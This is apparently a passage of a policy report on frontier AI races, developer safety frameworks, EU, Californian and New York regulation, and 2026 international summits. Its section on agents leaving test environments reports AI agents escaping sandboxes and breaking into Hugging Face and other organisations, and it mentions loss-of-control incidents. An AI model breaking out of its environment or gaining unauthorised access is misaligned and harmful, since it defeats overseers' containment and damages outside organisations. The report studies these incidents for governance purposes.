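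Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could slow the race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

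These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and then set the reward for arriving first so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The comparison between causes is more informative. Removing the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, before each lab is made to count the danger it creates for others. That share falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

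Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every research finding at once, since none could then get ahead. DeepSeek's release of R1 fell far short of that condition, because DeepSeek published a model while its main competitors kept theirs closed. The release gave those competitors a reason to hurry.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type, in which the unsafe choice earns more in every round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the company's own risk of losing everything it has earned. An accident with a frontier model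 could hurt careful developers too, so the game may understate the temptation to be unsafe. But the experiment may also overstate how unsafely developers would act, because volunteers have no lawyers, customers or boards to restrain them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have written this reasoning into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability, such as one that gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more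 protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unguarded model raises the overall danger and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. That is partly right, because a refusal does little to stop someone who has a substitute, which is also Commey's point about withheld models. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One weakness is that the least careful developer sets the minimum. If a rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

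In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's special conditions do not apply to these reviews. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, confirms that the company will continue to use the earlier framework.

Anthropic took longer to make its promises conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise to pause, which the company dropped in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and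 the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
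| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, when a developer is most tempted to release early. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. Unlike OpenAI, it has no explicit clause for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release. A promise to be careful if others are can work in a repeated game, as long as each side can see what the other does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and a single competitor that publishes nothing about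 its safeguards could make the second promise ineffective.

### Testing time, release pace and money

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes got less than a week, which one tester called "reckless". TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, and attributes the cuts to competition, particularly from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. The three accounts appear to draw on the same investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

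OpenAI gave a different reason for changing its methods that month. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Automation can save time without making a test worse, but it helps less with the slower studies that OpenAI calls "deep dives", such as laboratory trials and long attacks by human experts. OpenAI runs those only when its safety group asks for them. In October 2024, Anthropic had extended the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

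Later reports do not show that tests are steadily getting shorter. Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of attacks before its release in 2026, though a large team can reach that total in a few weeks. OpenAI shelved a planned model in September 2026 after internal safety tests, according to Reuters. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Outsiders still cannot easily track testing time. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests for major releases but does not mention their length.

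Release dates are easier to check. In April 2025, OpenAI listed six earlier releases for which it had published safety findings: the models GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, and the agents Operator and deep research. They came out between May 2024 and February 2025, less than two months apart on average. GPT-4o had come out fourteen months after GPT-4, although OpenAI updated GPT-4 in between. Four of the six came out in the six weeks after DeepSeek released R1. This timing does not prove that DeepSeek caused the rush, since OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December.

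Frequent releases can be safer if each model differs only a little from the last. But they also mean that extra testing uses up a larger share of the time a model spends on the market before its successor arrives. Four more weeks of tests use up about 7% of that time if it is 60 weeks, and half if it is eight.

A lot of investors' money also depends on AI's continued growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026, links roughly 40% of the American stock market to expectations about AI and calls data-centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. These figures do not show that any investor made a company cut a test. By that summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. The petition is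 closer to direct evidence because the signatories work at these companies, but it too describes a general pressure and not a particular decision.

### What rewards care

Companies also have commercial reasons to test. In the game, customers always prefer the model released first, but a bank responsible for every payment may wait for one that makes fewer mistakes. If full testing brought in more than 1 in extra sales from such customers, both developers would test without any rule. This incentive is strongest for faults that customers can see. A buyer will soon notice that a model gets invoices wrong, but has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help someone else make a virus.

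Concern for their reputation among employees can lead companies to address some of those hidden risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practice at one company spreads to others. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Amodei is an interested party, however, and the essay gives no figures for the hiring effect. He also concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". The pause in general releases is better evidence than these claims, since it delays products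 that Anthropic could otherwise sell.

Liability can act like the regulator's penalty, because a developer that expects to pay more than 1 in damages for shipping early will test. Families have already sued developers over deaths they blame on chatbots. In such cases the victim is known and the conversations are on record, but a court would find it much harder to trace an epidemic to one model's answers. Damages are also limited to what a company can pay, so a developer worth 20 can lose no more in court over an accident that costs the public 1,000 than over one that costs 20.

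Insurance could spread that cost and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. They could use it to police each other, set minimum standards and share safety research. Members would have good reason to be strict because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the insurer could not inspect developers that didn't join, and those developers could still release models early and take the members' customers.

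## August 2025 to December 2026: national and European laws and where their reach ends

A law can bind developers that would never join a mutual insurer or sign a pledge, if they do business where the law applies. By the end of 2025, the EU, California and New York had each passed a law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act is the strictest, and the only one of the three that lets officials take a model off the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish how they handle the worst risks and to report serious incidents.

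### What the EU requires

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Commission guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less.

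If a data centre has 10,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second. A training run using all of them would reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Frontier developers train with more chips than that, often for longer, so their main models are well above the threshold.

A developer must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is building a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. These risks include chemical, biological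 and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. The developer must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its servers against attack.

Under these laws, the developer tests its own model, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can then release the model without a licence or other prior approval.

### The code of practice

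Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how strong a safeguard must be. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to fill in such details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

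Under the safety chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This closely resembles the promise companies made in Seoul, and the developer still judges its own model first. But a regulator can now demand the evidence and punish a developer that has none. Mistral, for example, had still not published a full safety framework in July 2026, but as a signatory it must give one to the Commission.

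The Commission promised signatories of the code that it would concentrate on whether they follow it, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. It must also take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign, but it has the same duties under the Act and has to find its own way of showing that it meets them.

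### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had few means of enforcing the duties it supervised. It planned to rely on alerts from independent scientists in the meantime, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Its full powers, which its AI Office exercises, began on 2 August 2026.

If the office heard that a new model could help amateurs attack power stations, it would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". If the talks fail, the office can demand documents and test the model itself.

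The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Otherwise, the developer could use the logs to follow the tests and fix only the faults the testers were looking for.

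If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request stronger safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. In urgent cases, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. To do so, it needs a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that appears to show a breach of the Act. This interim order is the EU's closest equivalent to the American order against Fable 5.

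A fine takes longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings, and allows at least 21 days for a written answer. The developer can challenge the final decision at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### How much a fine would hurt

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million.

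| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | 11 days |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 11 days |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 27 days |

The maximum is therefore hardest on small developers. A large developer's decision depends on the expected fine, as in the race game of the previous section. If the developer with €50 billion in sales thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine is €150 million, or about one day's sales. The developer gains if an early release earns it more than that.

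Losing the EU market would cost much more than the maximum fine. Suppose the same developer makes a fifth of its sales, €10 billion a year, in the EU. After 55 days off the market, its lost sales would equal the maximum fine. This somewhat overstates the loss, because a developer that serves fewer customers also spends less on computing, while a fine comes straight out of its profits. If half of the revenue goes on serving customers, the two costs would be equal after about 110 days, and a year off the market would still cost over three times as much as the fine.

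But a withdrawal also hurts the EU. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built their work around the model would lose it immediately, and many of them would complain to the Commission rather than the developer. This makes withdrawal, the strongest power, also the hardest to use, except against a model that few Europeans depend on yet. It is therefore easiest to use in the first days after a release, when the office knows least about the model.

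### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's figure, and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
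|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Before release | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model's risks | Much the same as California |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
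| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The state laws punish developers that fail to publish or report, make false statements, or break their own frameworks. Neither law makes releasing a dangerous model an offence in itself, and neither lets officials take one off the market, as the Commission can. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. Fines can add up over many violations, but they are better suited to making companies publish and report than to stopping a launch.

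CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules, helps explain why the laws are so modest. In 2024, California's legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The industry fought the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The versions that became law stay closer to what leading companies already did. Some drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but under the final texts, developers only have to disclose whether they used it. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires it.

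The states also define catastrophe more narrowly than the EU does. Their laws and bills set thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU's rules also cover disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and harm to the environment. But California is clearer than the EU about internal use. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models inside the company.

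Even these limited laws face opposition from the US federal government. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Where European law begins

The EU's model rules apply when a company places a model "on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the company charges for it. The developer's nationality doesn't matter, so the Commission has authority over American and Chinese companies, but only if they bring their models to the EU.

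Suppose a developer releases a model in the United States and Japan but not in the EU, and a criminal in Ohio uses it to break into the computers of a hospital in Lyon. French prosecutors can pursue the criminal. But the developer has not placed the model on the European market, so it probably never had to do any tests for the Commission. The *EU AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) does extend to some foreign AI systems when people use their output in the EU. However, that provision covers systems, meaning finished products built around a model, and does not mention general-purpose models.

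The rule makes sense for products like toys or toasters, which can only hurt people where they are sold. An AI model can do harm in countries where it was never on sale, and before it goes on sale anywhere.

### The agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026, AI systems from two developers gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, had escaped from its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models powered the agent, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

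The United States had the strongest claim to jurisdiction over these cases because both developers and Hugging Face are American. California, where both developers have their headquarters, could ask whether they had followed their own frameworks, but it could threaten only small fines. Any country where a victim was based could investigate the break-in under its ordinary computer-crime laws. The EU's position was weaker. Both developers sell models there, but the Commission had to ask them whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

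The companies can defend themselves with Article 2(8), because both incidents happened during tests. The article excludes research, testing and development on a model before a developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, a developer's duties under the Act begin when the model is released or put into service, and only other laws could apply to anything that goes wrong earlier.

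One of several replies is that the exclusion ends when the model enters the market or goes into service. If an agent ran on a model that customers could already use, its developer could hardly claim that the test came before release. This reply is strong where it applies, but whether it applies depends on which models took part.

Another reply relies on the Act's purpose. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, so Recital 97 cannot by itself cancel Article 2(8).

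Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial that a developer runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent that escapes from a simulation into another company's computers is in the real world, but it fits that definition badly because nobody planned the trial.

### Internal use and the research exemption

A developer may also keep a model for its own staff. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a model internal indefinitely. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research, examines whether the Act covers such use.

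The EU AI Act arguably applies to models that a developer uses only internally. On this argument, a developer that wants useful work from a model builds it into a system with tools and permission to act. When staff start using that system, the developer has put it into service, because the Act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 then treats the model as though the developer had placed it on the market, so the model rules apply. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the view that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

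The Act has a separate exemption, Article 2(6), for models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A company could argue that improving its next model is research. Pistillo answers that the word "sole" excludes models with several uses, and that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The EU's chemicals law draws a similar line. Under that law, work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year counts as scientific research, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product research. Using a frontier model to write code for its successor looks more like the pilot plant. It is also hard to describe an agent that has got out of its test environment as under controlled conditions.

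The argument that the Act covers internal models is weakest on the phrase "in the Union". If engineers in Dublin use the model, the developer has probably put it into service in the EU, so the Act probably applies. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, on American servers, the developer can say that it has not yet put the model into service in the EU, and perhaps the Act does not apply. Pistillo himself calls this an open question, and no court has settled it.

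### Where the EU inquiries stand

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the incidents. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said on 9 October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question is whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. On the same day, the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

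Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. Its unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

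OpenAI could also use timing as a defence. Its agent broke into Hugging Face almost a year after the duties began to apply, but before the Commission's power to fine took effect. The Commission may find it easier to ask what the companies have changed since then. If it can show that models now on the European market have the same weaknesses, it could do this without winning the argument over the research exemption.

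### Published weights

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A developer can do this with a hosted model, but not with published weights.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the model duties began. Suppose it published a similar model today, and the Commission found a week later that the model gave real help with biological weapons. The Commission could tell DeepSeek to withdraw the model, and DeepSeek could delete the file from its own pages. But Article 93 is addressed to the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it against people who already have copies, in the EU or elsewhere.

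A fine might not work either, because a developer that gives its weights away may have few sales and no property in Europe, and the Commission cannot send officers to China to collect it. For open-weight models, powers that begin on the day of release come too late. The law has more influence before then, over developers that want to keep selling other products in the EU.

### Staff and access

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom only 34 work in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

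The 38 safety staff have roughly 61,000 working hours a year between them, assuming 1,600 hours each. Fable 5 alone went through thousands of hours of attacks before its release. If examining each model took 5,000 hours, the team could examine about twelve a year, provided it did nothing else. It can hire outside experts and use developers' own results to save some work, but it cannot closely check every important release. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter oversight, argues that the team should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

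Access to models used to be a separate problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of users its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in widely used software. Members of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the expertise to deal with such models. The EU's cybersecurity agency then depended on Anthropic's offer to let it use Mythos. Virkkunen replied that access would become mandatory in August "where necessary", according to Agence Europe.

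The new procedure rules have largely solved this problem for models that the Act covers. The rules do not help with a model that a developer keeps outside the EU. The Commission also has to know that a model exists before it can ask to see it, so it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers.

### Leaving Europe out

A developer that dislikes a region's rules can withhold its product there. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection, and the AI Act's duties for models were still a year away, but developers can respond to the Act in the same way. Meta later published the weights of such models under licences that excluded people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still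 find copies, so the licences mostly deterred businesses that wanted to stay within the law.

When a developer withholds a model from a jurisdiction, companies there cannot use it, but attackers elsewhere can still use it against them. Regulators there also lose their right to test it. A government that expects this may soften its rules in advance, even if no developer has threatened to withhold a model.

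How often it happens will depend on the money involved. The developer in the earlier example would give up €10 billion a year by leaving the EU, far more than any plausible bill for testing. Meta gave its models away, so it lost much less. A developer would lose even less by releasing a model in America first, learning from the complaints, and bringing it to Europe a few weeks later. In that case, the EU's rules would protect Europeans from a few weeks of local use but would not slow the race.

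### Pressure from a larger partner

Most of the developers the Commission supervises are American, and the American government has objected to the EU's digital rules in general. In the summer of 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A tariff on European cars could easily cost more than any AI fine would bring in and would hurt workers who have nothing to do with AI.

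It is hard to tell whether such threats work. The EU has relaxed part of the AI Act through amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. But European companies had also wanted a delay. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on the planned date, a few days after Trump's warning, and it used them against two American companies within about two months. If the Commission yields, it will probably do so less visibly, by imposing a small fine, holding a long dialogue or never opening an investigation. Civil-society groups wrote to the Commission before August to ask it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", because they expected the first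 few months to set the pattern for years.

### Can one market set the rules for all?

Defenders of the EU's approach point out that a company that has to meet strict rules in one large market often finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Apple, for instance, put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide after the EU passed a law requiring them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. If it works for frontier models, a treaty may be less necessary than it seems.

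EU law is likely to influence testing beyond Europe because developers train one model for the whole world. When a developer tests for the Commission whether its model can help make a virus, the result also applies in Brazil and Kenya. Nearly all the leading American developers have signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's code. CSIS finds that American state laws, the code and the Seoul commitments now share the same core: a published safety framework, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them.

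However, the resemblance does not prove that the EU caused it. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, and companies promised in Seoul to write such documents before the EU's code existed. CSIS describes governments and companies as having shaped each other's rules. The states also adopted the parts that companies found easiest to accept and left out the EU's wider list of risks. Illinois went further than the EU on compulsory outside evaluation, so at least one strict rule did not come from the EU.

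The effect should be weaker for release decisions. Apple would have needed two production lines to sell devices with two kinds of socket, but the operator of a hosted model can block a region or add a filter there by changing its software. A developer can therefore test once, to European standards, and still release the model elsewhere before the Commission is satisfied. Meta refused to sign the code and the main Chinese developers have not signed it, which also shows that the attraction of the European market has limits, at least for companies that give their models away.

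The Commission has not yet publicly used its new powers to keep a frontier model off the market, so nobody knows whether a European order would change a model's release worldwide, as the American order against Fable 5 did.

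## January to July 2026: summits and UN talks without binding rules

Between February and July 2026, governments discussed AI at large meetings in New Delhi, Évian, Geneva and Shanghai. None of these meetings created a duty to test a frontier model or hold one back.

### New Delhi and Évian

India hosted the successor to the Paris summit in February. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. Malay Mail (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers when the declaration came out on 21 February. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

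The declaration covers seven themes, including job training, energy use and access to computing power. On security, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for voluntary use. The declaration does not mention frontier models, testing before release or any condition for release. It is weaker on testing than the Bletchley declaration, in which governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particular responsibility to test them.

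The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They adopted nine declarations on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling, none of them mainly about frontier AI. One paragraph of the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (G7, 2026) deals with frontier models. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks, and a group of cybersecurity experts to share information "as appropriate". *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders' promise of "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. This is the closest they came to a commitment on testing, but it has no date and does not make a release depend on the result. *A summer of AI summits reveals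 a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaders' texts did not mention the reporting scheme for the G7's own Hiroshima code.

The leaders also had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where they talked largely about access to AI models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European leaders asked the United States to share its latest models. The American order had prompted talks about a "trusted partner" scheme to give other nations access to these models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

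In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models. Ministers were to finish the work in September. He wanted to keep the models away from people who might use them for attacks and from authoritarian regimes, which would exclude China from the platform.

### Geneva and Shanghai

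The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July. All 193 member states could take part, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 sent delegations. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue work towards a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure rules.

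The two-day meeting produced much less. Its chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary, and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" they observed: AI holds promise but has wide implications, gaps in computing power and skills persist, human rights and children need protection, and no single government or company can govern AI alone. None of these points seems to require any government to change what it does.

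Delegates did talk about testing. IISD (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety and red lines among four priorities. The next day, one of the chairs recalled, in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, that Guterres had also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Neither idea is among the four points.

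The Dialogue also received the first report of a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. That report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), is much blunter than the diplomats' texts. The panel writes that developers still set their own risk thresholds "without standardized evaluation or external verification", whereas outsiders assess medicines and aircraft. But the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it proposes no rule on release.

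China hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. At the conference, China presented itself as a partner that helps other countries build their own AI. Earlier in July, a Chinese research academy had invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Pooling methods could improve testing, but Tanner and colleagues report no conditions for releasing models in either initiative.

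Their account includes an anonymised discussion among experts, some of whom called the new organisation an optics exercise and noted that no Western country had joined. Western experts may have been sceptical from the start, but several also doubted what Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, could offer its 24 signatories.

### What a limit would cost the leading states

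The countries that host the leading developers would bear most of the cost of a limit on releases. Suppose a common limit costs developers 100 in delayed sales and prevents damage of 200 worldwide. A country with three-quarters of the industry and a quarter of the damage bears 75 of the cost and avoids 50 of the damage, for a net loss of 25. The other countries together bear 25 and avoid 150, for a net gain of 125.

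The three-quarters figure is roughly realistic. According to the United Nations panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The other numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. For example, if the limit prevented damage of more than 300, even the leading country would gain from it.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States needs little from other countries on AI because it can regulate at home whenever it wants. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues make the same argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. The Évian summit fits this argument well, because a treaty would have added little except limits on the United States. The American government had just stopped a model worldwide with an order to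 one company. It also had testing agreements with five leading developers, and on 2 June President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release.

In the example, the other countries could compensate the leading country, since they gain five times what it loses. Leicht thinks the United States might want help with manufacturing, export controls or military bases. But he finds it unwilling to make even minor concessions to allies in return, which makes such a deal unlikely.

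### What consensus removes

A host who wants every government to endorse one text must remove anything that any of them rejects. If each government independently has a 97% chance of accepting a particular sentence, the chance that all seven in a group of seven will accept it is 0.97^7, or about 81%. With 90 governments, as in New Delhi, the chance falls to about 6%.

Real governments follow their allies, so a sentence would have a better chance of surviving than that. But the New Delhi declaration looks like a product of this process. Its signatories "take note of" several initiatives, a phrase diplomats use when they do not want to endorse something, and the text repeatedly calls those initiatives voluntary. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that UN negotiations by consensus also tend towards the lowest common denominator.

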